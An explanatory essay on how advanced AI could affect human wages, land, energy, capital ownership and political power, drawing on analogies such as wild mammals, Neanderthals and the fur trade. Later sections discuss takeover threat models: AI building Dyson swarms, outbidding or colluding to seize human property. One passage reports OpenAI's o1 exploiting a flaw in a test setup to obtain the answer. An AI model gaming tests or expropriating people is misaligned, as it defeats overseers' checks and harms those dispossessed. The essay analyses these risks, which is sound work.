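Even people who love live music may spend a shrinking share of their income on it. Trammell imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia, who might predict that once automation gave people all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many other things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny.

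Albrecht, who disagrees with Trammell but takes him seriously, repeats another of Trammell's examples. Original Coke's share of the American soda market has fallen from half to less than a fifth because companies kept introducing new drinks, even though many people still like the original. Human services also take time, so people who spend an evening at a concert can't spend it on whatever entertainment AI can offer.

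If people tire of automated goods, most spending could instead go to human work, however much machines produce. The world has vastly more transistors than it once did, but according to research that Patel mentions, computing's share of spending has fallen because each extra transistor became worth so much less. Spending could shift to human work if the same happened to everything machines make. Trammell thinks this is possible but expects human work to end up with a negligible share.

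#### Money that leaks out

Patel argues that even if people paid one another for coffee and dancing, they would also buy automated goods. The money they spent on those goods would leave the human economy, and little would come back, because machines wouldn't pay a human barista to make them coffee.

This can be written as a small model. Suppose people spend everything they earn, and a share *s* of it goes to other people for their work. *W* is their total wages and *K* is their income from everything else, such as shares, rent and public support. Then

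W = s(W + K), so W = sK / (1 − s)

If people have $100 of income besides wages and spend 60% of their total income on one another's work, their wages come to $150. If they spend only 20% on it, their wages fall to $25. But if their other income has meanwhile grown to $1,000, their wages are $250, even though four-fifths of their spending goes to machines. Shifting spending to machines therefore doesn't lower people's wages as long as their other income grows enough.

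People with no other income could not keep buying automated goods, just as a country that exports nothing can't keep paying for imports. If they still had the land and tools to work for one another, they would lose access to the automated economy but still have their own.

### A border between the two economies

Some separation between AI markets and the human economy might be useful. Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of markets where AI agents trade with one another. They call it permeable if events inside it can easily affect the human economy, and vice versa. They expect a large and very permeable one to emerge by accident, which in practice would mean that AI agents join the existing economy.

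A major concern about AI systems trading with one another is contagion. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading is thought to have made share prices collapse faster than people could react. Far more capable AI agents could cause a similar crash in the markets for other things people depend on.

One suggestion from Tomašev and colleagues is to give AI agents a currency of their own. Suppose two people's assistants both want the same hotel room. One can give up the room in return for some of this currency, then spend it later on something its user cares about more. Exchanging the currency for ordinary money would require some human oversight, so a crash among the agents would have less effect on wages and savings. They accept that a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents have to book real hotels and buy from businesses.

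Such a border works against integration, because every check at the exchange makes it more expensive for AI systems to deal with people but not with one another. Rules that slow down only large, sudden movements of money would do less harm than a fee on every purchase. Either would be hard to introduce, because no single company or government controls how open the border is. A country that tightened its own rules might just push the trade to other countries.

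### Agents that bargain and set prices

Researchers have tested AI agents as buyers and sellers. In negotiation experiments that Tomašev and colleagues cite, more capable AI assistants tended to get better deals for their users. Hadfield and Koh report that the differences between models were large. If assistants negotiated every purchase, someone with a weaker one might pay 2% more for everything. People could be fully integrated into this economy and still receive a steadily smaller share of it.

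AI shoppers could also help people by checking every seller, which should push prices down. But sellers use AI too, and in repeated pricing games, independent AI agents have learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Hadfield and Koh also cite evidence of this from German petrol stations after pricing algorithms arrived in 2017.

One explanation is that the algorithms don't experiment enough. If an algorithm tries an aggressive move, loses money through bad luck and never tries it again, all the sellers can settle into charging high prices. In one study, forcing the algorithms to explore more moved prices back toward the competitive level.

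## Competition for land and energy

AI systems that traded mainly with one another would still compete with people for land and electricity. Suppose a family rents a plot where it grows 3 tonnes of grain a year. It needs 2 tonnes to live, so it can pay at most 1 tonne in rent. A company offers to farm the plot with machines that also grow 3 tonnes but need only half a tonne for upkeep, so it can pay up to 2.5 tonnes. The landlord rents to the company, and the family loses the plot even though its harvest hasn't fallen and nobody meant it harm.

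If the family had owned the plot, they could have rented it to the company for 2.4 tonnes and lived on the rent. A hare living in the hedge can't pay or collect rent. When the company removes the hedge to make room for larger machines, the hare loses its home, possibly without the company ever knowing it was there.

Both losses depend on the supply of land being fixed. If there were empty land of the same quality nearby, the family and the hare could move. The same shortage of land that lowers wages when AI workers multiply can also leave people with nowhere to live on their own terms.

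### What happened to wild mammals

People have taken land from other species for thousands of years, usually only to grow food. One measure of the result is biomass, the total mass of living things. The table shows two estimates for mammals, in millions of tonnes.

| | Bar-On and colleagues (carbon only) | Greenspoon and colleagues (live weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Wild land mammals | 3 | 20 |
| Wild marine mammals | 4 | 40 |
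| People | 60 | 390 |
| Livestock | 100 | 630 |

Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, combined hundreds of earlier studies and counted only the carbon in each animal. Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, counted total body weight, including water, so their figures are several times larger. The proportions are similar, with people weighing about 20 times as much in total as wild land mammals, and livestock about 30 times as much as those wild mammals.

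The total biomass of wild mammals is uncertain because most of them have never been counted. Greenspoon and colleagues had population figures for 392 land species, about 6% of the total, according to Scientific American. The available counts cover about half of the biomass, and a machine-learning model trained on them estimated the rest, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science. The plausible range is 13 to 38 million tonnes for wild land mammals and 20 to 80 million tonnes for marine mammals.

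Santini and colleagues multiplied local population densities by the size of each species' range and estimated a combined weight of 55 million tonnes for only 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, object that biologists tend to study animals where they are common. They calculate that Santini's method would give Australia 20 eastern grey kangaroos for every person. Even 55 million tonnes is only about a seventh of the weight of humanity, so the dispute hardly affects the comparison with people.

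Estimates of the change over time are less certain. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that wild mammals contained about 40 million tonnes of carbon before people helped to wipe out many large species, between roughly 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. That would mean a sixfold fall. They warn that the early figure is very hard to estimate. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that researchers have underestimated how many large plant-eaters there once were, which would make the fall even larger.

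Between 1850 and today, the total live weight of wild mammals fell from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million, while that of people and domesticated animals grew to 1.1 billion tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science. Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025) reports that wild mammals' share of all mammal biomass fell from around half in 1850 to about 5% in 2020.

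#### Hunting and lost habitat

Some of this harm came from hunting rather than competition. Whalers killed whales for their oil and meat, not because the whales were in the way, as the hare was. Nautilus puts the fall in marine mammals since 1850 at about 70%, mostly from whaling and other hunting, with some recovery after an international ban on commercial whaling took effect in 1986.

The two causes are harder to separate on land. Livestock farming occupies more than a quarter of the world's land surface, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*, which lists land-use change among the main causes of species loss worldwide. But hunters often reach a forest before farmers clear it, and roads and fields make the remaining animals easier to hunt.

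In the Caatinga, a dry forest region in Brazil, it is hard to separate the effects of hunting on mammals from those of habitat loss. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* compares the medium-sized and large mammal species that should live at 73 sites with those that do. When one typical body weight is counted for each species present, the average total per site fell from 390 kilograms to 90. Large species declined most, which is consistent with both hunting, because hunters prefer big animals, and habitat loss, because big animals need more space. The sites with the most mammals left were in protected areas, where the law limits both hunting and habitat loss.

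As farming grew, people and livestock replaced many wild mammals, and the total mass of mammals increased. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that it rose about fourfold, partly because fields and fertiliser produce far more food for people and livestock than wild land does. The planet could therefore have supported everyone alive today and more wild mammals than it does. Wild mammals got none of the increase because they had no claim to it and most had nothing to trade for a share.

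### Whether trade displaced the Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and Asia for more than 300,000 years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, around the time modern humans arrived in Europe. *How trade saved humanity from biological exclusion*, a 2005 economics paper by Horan, Bulte and Shogren, suggests that trade among modern humans caused the Neanderthals' extinction. In its model, both species hunt the same limited supply of game, but only modern humans divide up the work and trade.

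In The Economist's *Homo economicus?* (2005), the best human hunters hunt full-time, while the others make clothes and tools and trade them for meat. The humans all eat better and have more surviving children. Their larger population eats more of the game, which leaves less for Neanderthals.

Suppose a band has five good hunters, who can each bring home 4 kilograms of meat in a full day, and five poor ones, who can each bring home 1. If everyone spends half the day hunting and half making gear, the band gets 12.5 kilograms. If they specialise, with the good hunters hunting all day and the poor ones making all the gear, it gets 20. A Neanderthal band whose members all hunted 20% better but did not specialise would get only 15.

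In the economists' simulations, Neanderthals die out 2,500 to 30,000 years after meeting modern humans, depending on the inputs, and they can die out even when they are the better hunters.

This example applies Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage to a case where a third party does not trade. Trade benefits both the human hunter and the human toolmaker, but it harms the Neanderthals. If AI systems likewise became richer by trading with one another, they could afford to bid more for land and energy that people need. Their trade would produce real gains, but the theory does not imply that people who took no part in it would receive any of them.

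Trade is not the only advantage that could have this effect. Chu (2025), in *A Malthusian Model of Hybridization in Human Evolution*, gives a model in which people hunt and gather on a fixed area of land without trading at all. Leaving out interbreeding, each group grows or shrinks like this:

next generation = Ω × (Z / N)^(1−α) × current generation

Z is the amount of land, N is the number of people living on it, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much hunting depends on effort. Ω combines a group's skill and effort at finding food, the number of children its members want, and the resources needed to raise each child. Both groups have the same amount of land per person, so the group with the higher Ω grows relative to the other in every generation.

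If one group's Ω is only 2% lower, its size relative to the other group halves about every 34 generations, or 850 years, and falls to a thousandth of its original value after about 8,500 years. The model involves no fighting, and hardly anyone would notice the change over a lifetime.

#### How well the archaeology fits

Some evidence suggests that early modern humans exchanged goods. According to Newswise, the economists point to stone tools and other materials that travelled long distances, and to the lack of similar evidence for trade or specialised work among Neanderthals. *Far-reaching hunter-gatherer networks during the Last Glacial Maximum in Western Europe* later traced stone tools found in central Spain to sources 600 to 700 kilometres away in France. But those tools travelled long after the Neanderthals had disappeared, and most stone from the period moved much shorter distances.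 The researchers also think the tools were symbolic gifts that kept distant groups on good terms. None of this evidence establishes that hunters were feeding full-time toolmakers 40,000 years ago.

The idea that modern humans were generally more capable than Neanderthals has also lost support. *Neandertal Demise* (Villa and Roebroeks, 2014) reviewed the archaeological evidence for modern human superiority in weapons, hunting and other skills, and did not find differences large enough to explain the Neanderthals' extinction. *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark* argues that many researchers assume the survivors must have been superior.

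In other simulations, Neanderthals can die out even if humans have no advantage over them. Offord's *Homo sapiens Might Not Be Responsible for Neanderthal Demise* describes one in which inbreeding and bad luck could wipe out a small Neanderthal population without any competition. In another, a steady trickle of human migrants usually replaces the Neanderthals within 12,000 years, according to Archaeology Magazine's *New Thoughts on the Extinction of Neanderthals* (2017). That model assumes that one species has to die out, so it can only show which one and how fast.

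Chu cites estimates that about 2% of the DNA of people from Europe and Asia comes from Neanderthals, so some Neanderthals joined the population that replaced them.

Horan and colleagues therefore give a sound account of how trade could displace outsiders, but their evidence that it displaced the Neanderthals is weak. Their range of 2,500 to 30,000 years is also too wide to test against the dates. In a later paper, *Coevolutionary Investments in Human Speech and Trade* (2006), Horan, Bulte and Shogren ask why only one species would have traded. They answer that speech makes trade easier and trade makes speech more useful, so two similar species could develop very differently. This is plausible but even harder to check.

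### Electricity, land and water in 2025 and 2026

AI data centres already compete with people for inputs whose supply is fixed or grows slowly, such as land and electricity. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres, which also do work unrelated to AI, used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and projects that their share will reach almost 3% by 2030.

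Data centres' demand for electricity is concentrated in a few places. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that they used 4.4% of electricity in the United States in 2023, up from 1.9% in 2018, and expected them to use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. In Ireland, they used 22% in 2024, according to the country's statistics office.

Some households are paying more for electricity as a result. PJM, which runs the power grid from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions that set how much power stations are paid to be available when demand is high. The price rose from $29 per megawatt a day for the year starting in June 2024 to $270 for the following year and $329 for the year after. PJM's independent market monitor attributed 63% of the cost for 2025–26 to data centres, including some not yet built. Electricity bills in New Jersey rose by 17% to 20% in June 2025, largely because of the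 2025–26 auction.

More demand does not always raise bills, though. A 2025 study by researchers at Lawrence Berkeley and the consulting firm Brattle found that American states where electricity use grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. Much of a grid's cost is fixed. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year and delivers a million megawatt-hours, or $100 per megawatt-hour. If a data centre raises demand by 20% and the existing grid can handle it, the cost per megawatt-hour falls to about $83. If the data centre needs new lines and power stations that add $50 million a year, the cost rises to $125, unless regulators make the data centre pay for them.

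Disputes over land and water are also mostly local. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents objected to the water and power it would use. The developer went ahead outside the city with a design that cools the computers with air, which saves water but generally takes more electricity. By August 2026 the debate had spread enough that Noah Smith wrote against banning all new data centres.

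The amount of land needed is still small. Solar farms supplying all the electricity American data centres used in 2023 would have covered about half a million acres, assuming that each megawatt of panels takes up six acres and produces a quarter of its maximum output on average. That is less than 1% of the land that once fed America's horses and mules. Water use is also modest nationally. One well-known estimate is that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, evaporated about 700,000 litres, roughly what six Americans use at home in a year. Water use is a more serious problem in a dry town that hosts several large data centres.

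### Shortages that end and scarcity that lasts

A high electricity price may reflect a temporary shortage rather than long-run scarcity. Suppose a new power station can make a profit at $60 a megawatt-hour and a rush of data centres pushes the price to $150. Investors will build power stations until the price comes back down. Building was slow in 2025 because gas turbine manufacturers had years of orders to fill and new plants waited a long time to connect to the grid. But factories can make more turbines, solar panels and transformers.

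People can still be hurt while they wait. Suppose a computer chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, and the chip rents for $2 an hour. Each megawatt-hour then brings in about $1,400, many times what an American household pays for it. A company that has already bought the chips would keep them running at almost any electricity price. In a severe shortage, such companies would outbid households in a simple auction, so households rely on regulators and long-term contracts to avoid having to compete in one.

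Scarcity lasts, however long investors have to respond, if each new unit of supply costs more than the one before. Land is the clearest example. If American data centres' use of electricity grew a thousandfold from its 2023 level, the solar farms needed to power them would cover about a fifth of the country, based on the earlier calculation. More efficient panels and panels on roofs or at sea would reduce the land needed, but a few more rounds of growth would offset the reduction.

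Nuclear reactors need less land, but all the energy they release ends up as heat. A hundred times humanity's current energy use would warm the planet by about 0.7°C, even without greenhouse gas emissions. If energy use grew by 20% a year, the AI economy's growth rate in some earlier examples, it would reach that level in about 25 years. Energy use could not grow much further on Earth without making the planet hard to live on.

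### Why a small cost might not save the Earth

Some supporters of rapid AI development argue that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to bother people, because space has far more energy and material than the Earth. Yudkowsky disagrees, arguing that an AI that wanted all the Sun's energy would have no reason to leave Earth even its tiny share, about 4.5 parts in ten billion, unless it valued doing so.

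He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77, the same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily spare the money, but he wouldn't send it to someone just because they wanted it. Offering to sell him a biscuit for $77 might not work either, even if he would enjoy it that much, because he can buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, people could trade for their sunlight only if they could use it to make something more valuable to an AI than whatever the AI could make with that sunlight itself.

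An AI could collect the Sun's energy by building a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated in 2013 that robots could take Mercury apart for material in 31 years. Each batch of collectors would power the building of the next, so most of the work would happen in the last four years. People on Earth would see little change in sunlight for most of the 31 years. Once complete, the swarm would block the light that plants need, unless its builders left a gap.

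The gap would have to be larger than Yudkowsky's figure implies, because light reaches us from the whole face of the Sun, which is much wider than the Earth. Collectors at Mercury's distance would have to leave open about 14 millionths of the swarm's area, equivalent to about $2.3 million of Arnault's fortune. If the collectors couldn't move aside as the Earth went round, they would have to leave an empty band of about 0.7%, equivalent to $1.3 billion. More collectors farther out could catch most of the light that passed through the gap but missed the Earth, though an AI would have to build them. All of these are still small fractions, and Yudkowsky's point applies to each of them.

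The argument also depends on at least one AI wanting that much energy. Yudkowsky expects this because companies compete to build AI that keeps trying when a problem is hard, and would replace one that was easily satisfied. His example is a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the test's setup, started the program and had it print the answer.

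o1's behavior is good evidence of persistence, but much weaker evidence that an AI would seek unlimited energy, since o1 needed nothing more once it had the answer. Goals that can never be completed, such as raising the value of a fund, are more worrying. If several AI systems were free to expand, just one with such a goal could fill the sky with solar collectors unless the others stopped it.

#### An AI that cares a little

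The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that an AI might care about people slightly, even if its developers failed to give it the values they wanted. Because people need so little, slight concern could be enough for the AI to leave them the resources they need. The bodies of eight billion people use about 800 billion watts, around five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

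To protect people, an AI's concern would have to be for people as they are, living lives they would choose. An AI that valued something only loosely related, such as smiling faces or brains in a particular state, might use its resources for those instead. The concern would also have to be strong enough for the AI to give up whatever resources sparing people required at the time. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources might leave the Earth some sunlight late in its expansion. Near the start, when all of its mines and factories were on Earth, sparing the planet could require it to give up a large share of its resources.

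The way people treat wild animals offers some support for Christiano's view. Many people care slightly about them, and we have set aside parks and mostly stopped hunting whales. These measures have kept many species alive, but at a fraction of their former numbers and largely on land that nobody badly wanted. If AI cared slightly about people, it might leave us in a similar position.

Yudkowsky's argument does not rule out an AI that spares people because it cares about them. Separately, he thinks developers don't know how to make an AI care about people. If he is right, the size of the solar system won't help people, though they might survive even in a crowded one if developers can make an AI care about them.

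#### Deals and the cost of a fight

People could also bargain while they still have something AI needs. In 2026 they own the chip factories, power stations and land, and they could try to hand over control only on the condition that they keep a share of the Earth. But they could no longer punish cheating afterwards, so the deal would depend on the AI's honesty or on several AI systems enforcing one another's agreements.

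Some of Yudkowsky's readers think concern for its reputation might stop an AI from wiping out the people who made it, because doing so would make it look like a bad partner to other AI systems, including any it might meet from other stars. This would work only if the other systems found out and took a betrayal of people as a sign of how the AI would treat them. They might see no connection, much as one farmer doesn't distrust another for clearing out a rabbit warren.

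Barnett argues that trading with people could be easier than taking what they live on, because people would fight hard to keep it and existing laws and institutions would make taking it harder. He is probably right about AI systems that are only somewhat more capable than people. Resistance and institutions offer less protection as the gap in capability grows. They also protect better against open attacks than gradual ones, because people may have nobody to fight when rents and electricity prices rise a little every year.

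#### Cheaper resources elsewhere

AI might leave Earth long before it had used up the planet, because space might be a better place to expand. Sunlight is stronger near Mercury, space has no weather, and a machine there can get rid of its heat without warming Earth's oceans.

For this to protect people, moving into space would have to become cheap before AI took over much of the land and energy on Earth. Launching the first factories would take a great deal of both. Other AI systems would also have to leave the Earth alone after they had used up the material that was easier to reach, and keep the gap in the swarm open as old collectors drifted and broke down. An AI indifferent to people might leave the gap at first because it gave up almost nothing by doing so, then fill it when doing so became more convenient.

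## Whether people stay in the economy as owners

The family that lost its rented plot could have lived on the rent if it had owned the land. Working horses never had this option because they owned nothing. People own land, companies and, in 2026, AI systems, so they could live on the income from these even if their work became worth very little. This is probably the most important difference between people and horses.

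In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) argues that ownership could also support wages, because he expects the owners of AI to spend much of their gains on things people provide, such as health care and restaurant service. He concedes that the owners could instead spend the money on new AI-made goods, as Trammell expects. Even if Tabarrok is right, workers would benefit only if they could provide something the owners want.

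### Living on capital income

Suppose a couple earn $80,000 a year, spend $50,000 and own $500,000 of shares, which pay a 4% dividend, or $20,000 a year. If they lose their jobs to AI and nothing else changes, they have to sell shares to cover the other $30,000, and their savings run out after about 13 years. But AI should also make companies more profitable. If their dividends triple to $60,000, the couple can live on them and reinvest $10,000 a year.

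Their neighbour earned the same wages but rents her flat and owns no shares. She has no income in either case, so she needs help from relatives, a charity or the state.

Trammell and Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. About 42% owned no shares in 2022. In 2023, the richest 1% of households owned 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the poorer half owned 1%.

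Imagine 100 households that own shares in these proportions and all earn the same wage. Together they produce $10 million a year, of which 60% goes to wages. Then AI takes over all the work, so all the income goes to shareholders.

| Income of each household | Before AI | After AI, same output | After AI, ten times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest household | $2.2 million | $5.4 million | $54 million |
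| Next 9 | $233,000 | $433,000 | $4.3 million |
| Next 40 | $66,000 | $15,000 | $150,000 |
| Poorer 50 (average) | $61,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 |

If a household needs $40,000 a year to live, 90 of the 100 households can't live on their shares unless output grows. If output grows tenfold, the middle 40 are more than twice as rich as before, even without working, but the poorest 50 still get less than $40,000 a year from their shares.

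The table leaves out houses, bonds and public benefits. Houses matter most to poorer owners, since real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house would gain little value from automation because it plays no part in making chips or robots. That would make it a poor investment, but homeowners still need much less income than renters.

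### How ownership could concentrate

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate over the generations, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because tools need workers to use them, and a carpenter gains little from a third hammer. So as the rich accumulated capital, each piece of it earned less, while workers earned more because they had more tools to use. Robots that don't need workers would stay useful however many there were, which would remove this check on inequality.

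Small differences in returns then lead to large differences in wealth. If two families start with the same wealth and reinvest everything, one that earns 15% a year on private companies will have almost four times as much after 30 years as one that earns 10% on shares anyone can buy.

Trammell and Patel expect such a gap because fast-growing young companies increasingly stay private. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Much of a young technology company's value lies in ideas it can't publish without helping its competitors. Large investors can pay experts to examine the company in confidence, but small investors can't, so they offer less for the shares.

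Poor countries would have a similar problem. They have often grown faster than rich ones because they could import equipment that made their workers more productive. If machines can run without workers, poor countries lose this advantage, and each country's income depends mostly on the capital it already has. Owning natural resources would help some countries, but natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries, including about half in South Africa.

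Families can lose fortunes too. Today the heirs can at least get jobs, but Trammell and Patel write that in a fully automated economy, a family that spent its capital could almost never earn it back. They expect the rich to use trusts to stop their descendants from spending too much. Over time, nearly everything would belong to those who started out richest, saved the most and took suitable risks.

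#### Would capital really take everything?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share of income can rise far without reaching 100%. People stop investing when the next machine earns too little to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and loses 30% of its value in a year, mostly because better robots come out. If investors also want 3% for waiting, the robot has to earn $33,000 that year. For capital to keep growing without limit, the next robot must earn enough to cover both, however many robots there already are. Albrecht thinks capital's share might settle at 70% or 80% instead.

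How much output grows could decide whether people without shares are rich or poor. With wages at 20% of output, each household in the 100-household economy would earn $200,000 from work if output grew tenfold, but only $20,000 if output didn't grow.

Albrecht's threshold may be easier to meet than it looks. Better and cheaper robots reduce the value of old ones, but they also let investors buy more machinery with the same money. The amount of useful machinery could therefore keep growing even if each machine quickly became obsolete.

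#### Would the owners be people?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions but doubts that people would remain the main owners. He argues that if AI systems could own property, those that aimed for the highest returns and spent nothing on themselves would end up with nearly all of it. If AI systems could not own property, they would have trouble trading.

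Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, also expects people's share of capital to fall to roughly zero. One reason is that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, which AI systems would probably spot first. Small investors can't easily protect themselves by buying a little of everything, since someone who owned shares in every carriage maker in 1900 would still have missed the growth of the car industry.

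Mowshowitz is less worried about inequality among people. He would gladly accept a long life with a thousand times his present wealth, even if someone else owned whole galaxies. But he agrees that great wealth can buy political power, and then people's smaller holdings depend on how the wealthy use that power.

### What property depends on

Kulveit points out in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* that owning a share or a house often means that the owner's name is in a company or government database. That record is valuable only as long as courts and police enforce it. Most economic models take this enforcement for granted, which Kulveit sees as a hidden assumption about who will hold power.

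Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have protected people's rights partly because they needed people in three ways:

- **Taxes.** A government that lives on its citizens' taxes wants them to be productive, so it has reason to educate them and let them prosper. In South Korea and Taiwan, this kind of investment under authoritarian governments helped bring about democracy two generations later.
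- **Soldiers and police.** They can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats the families they come from risks a coup.
- **Officials and ordinary compliance.** Clerks and judges use their own judgement when they apply a law, and no state can force everyone to obey all the time.

AI could replace people in all of these roles. Governments that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Because they depend less on taxes, they can be less responsive to their citizens, and they can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

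The usual remedy is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which solves the economic problem by making people dependent on the state. The government would gain power over citizens because they need its payments, and they would lose some of the influence they had when it needed their taxes.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive. People can get power from their ability to do damage as well as from their work, and AI may spread that ability more widely, for instance by making biological weapons easier to build. They compare power to physical fitness, which people once got from work and now get from the gym. A society could likewise find a deliberate way to share power once people no longer get it from work.

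Kulveit replies that biological weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If ordinary people could threaten the state this way, it would also have a reason to want fewer of them. This reply is strong against the idea of relying on threats but weaker against the gym comparison, since courts and elections are also deliberate ways to share power and can work without such threats.

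#### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe a society sliding toward disaster, with each change reinforcing the others and no serious opposition. But people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank, and workers who expect AI to take their jobs may organise before it does. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt society as much as the technology itself.

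Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of their growing wealth on influencing voters and governments. Nobody can say which side would win, but resistance has a better chance early on, while companies still need people's work and a strike can stop production. Once a company has replaced its workers, a strike by them would cost it almost nothing.

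### The fur trade around the Great Lakes

From the mid-seventeenth century, French traders and officials dealt with Native peoples around the Great Lakes who had furs to sell and warriors to offer as allies. In *The Middle Ground*, the historian Richard White (1991) describes how the two sides often misunderstood each other but developed customs that both could accept. The French governor handed out gifts and settled quarrels, as his allies expected of a father. French officials complained about the expense and tedium, but they gained more influence by giving gifts and mediating than by using force.

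White thinks such an arrangement requires a rough balance of power and two sides that need each other. Whites could "neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them", and that situation lasted in some form for well over a century. After Britain defeated France, the British commander in North America cut back on gifts to Native people. Pontiac and other Native leaders went to war in 1763, and the British returned to something like the French system.

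After the War of 1812, American territories and then states replaced the older arrangements. Kiel explains in *Re-drawing the Line* that the peace treaty set no boundaries for Native lands, and many of Britain's Native allies felt betrayed. With the British gone from the region, the United States saw little need for Native allies. British business was also shifting from furs, which Native hunters supplied, to grain and raw materials.

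Fur traders needed hunters who knew the land, but farmers and loggers mainly needed the land itself. In principle, their demand for land should have made Native peoples rich. Suppose a forest yields $100 of furs a year, and a logging company could earn $500 a year from it. If the company had to respect the owners' claim, it might pay them $300 a year, far more than the furs would bring. But owners can get such a price only if they are free to refuse, and by the time farmers and loggers wanted the land, the United States could increasingly dictate terms.

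In an 1837 treaty, Ojibwe bands gave up much of what is now northern Wisconsin and part of Minnesota, which opened huge pine forests to loggers. They kept the right to hunt, fish and gather there. Local governments and residents obstructed these rights for generations, until federal courts upheld them in 1983 and 1999. The claims outlasted the fur trade, but the Ojibwe could not fully use them for almost 150 years.

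#### Usefulness or power?

Historians disagree about how equal the earlier relationship was. According to White's account of his critics, Gilles Havard thinks the French dominated, partly through mediation. James Merrell sees mostly mistrust in nearby Pennsylvania and doubts that the two sides ever found much common ground. White answers that French officials had to adopt largely Native forms of mediation, and that people who traded, married and fought together must have understood one another to some extent.

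In *What Is the Middle Ground, Anyway?* (2006), Philip Deloria admires White's book but warns against applying its central idea too widely. He thinks the idea fits few other times and places because it requires the parties to have roughly equal power. White agrees that such arrangements were hard to produce.

The same caution applies to AI. White attributes the final breakdown to Native people's loss of the power to compel accommodation, so the end of the fur trade can't explain it alone. Usefulness and power were also hard to separate, because what made Native warriors valuable allies also made them dangerous enemies. Having two empires to choose between helped Native people too, as a second buyer helps any seller.

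People start from a stronger position with AI than Native peoples had with the United States, because they write the laws and own the machines. But that history suggests that a legal claim alone is not enough. Such claims were most at risk when the owners had lost their power and others badly wanted what they owned.

### People who keep their rights without working

People do not automatically lose their rights when employers stop needing them. Most pensioners no longer work, yet they keep their homes, savings and votes, as do people with disabilities who have never been able to work. Young children can own property, although adults manage it for them.

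But these groups have protections that might not carry over to a world run by AI. Workers support pensioners partly because the pensioners are their parents and partly because they expect to become pensioners themselves, which an AI system would not expect. Pensioners also vote, and the judges and soldiers of their state are people like their own children.

Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has stayed one while growing rich from oil revenue, which doesn't depend on taxing its people's work. This suggests that strong institutions can survive sudden wealth if they are in place before it arrives. But Norway still taxes wages and needs people to do nearly everything, so it hasn't tested whether those institutions would survive if the state no longer depended on its citizens for taxes and labor.

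Together, these cases suggest that people would be unlikely to lose their property soon after losing their jobs. They don't show how long people would keep it if everyone stopped working at once and AI systems did the governing as well as the work.

### A legal order shared with AI systems

AI systems might protect people's property because they would need the same laws themselves. Robin Hanson has long argued that having laws that both people and future machines accept matters more than whether the machines share human values. Machines would need contracts and property to deal peacefully with one another. If they broke the law to rob people, each would have reason to fear that it might be robbed next.

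The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people should give capable AI systems basic legal rights, including rights to own property and make contracts. An AI system without rights has little to lose from a conflict, since people can switch it off or take what it produces. If it could own things and trust people to pay what they owed, it would gain from keeping the peace.

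How much AI systems would gain by respecting people's property depends on what people can offer in trade. Suppose AI systems earn $3 billion a year from trading with a group of people, and could instead seize property worth $40 billion, which would end the trade for good. Leaving interest aside, 20 years of trade is worth $60 billion, more than the property. If the group's work loses most of its value and the trade falls to $500 million a year, 20 years of trade is worth only $10 billion. The AI systems would then need another reason not to take the property.

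A reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that a lot depends on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing something. But comparative advantage alone doesn't guarantee that trade with people is worth much, so the proposal to give AI systems property rights probably works best while they still need people's help.

Hanson's argument depends on AI systems being unable to rob people without putting their own property at risk, whether or not people stay useful. Mowshowitz objects that the systems could agree to take people's property while respecting one another's, as powerful groups have often done to wealthy groups with little power. American settlers, for instance, could trust the courts to protect their farms from other settlers even though much of the land had come from Native peoples. An electronic register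 of owners could help the systems single out people's property by showing which owners are human.

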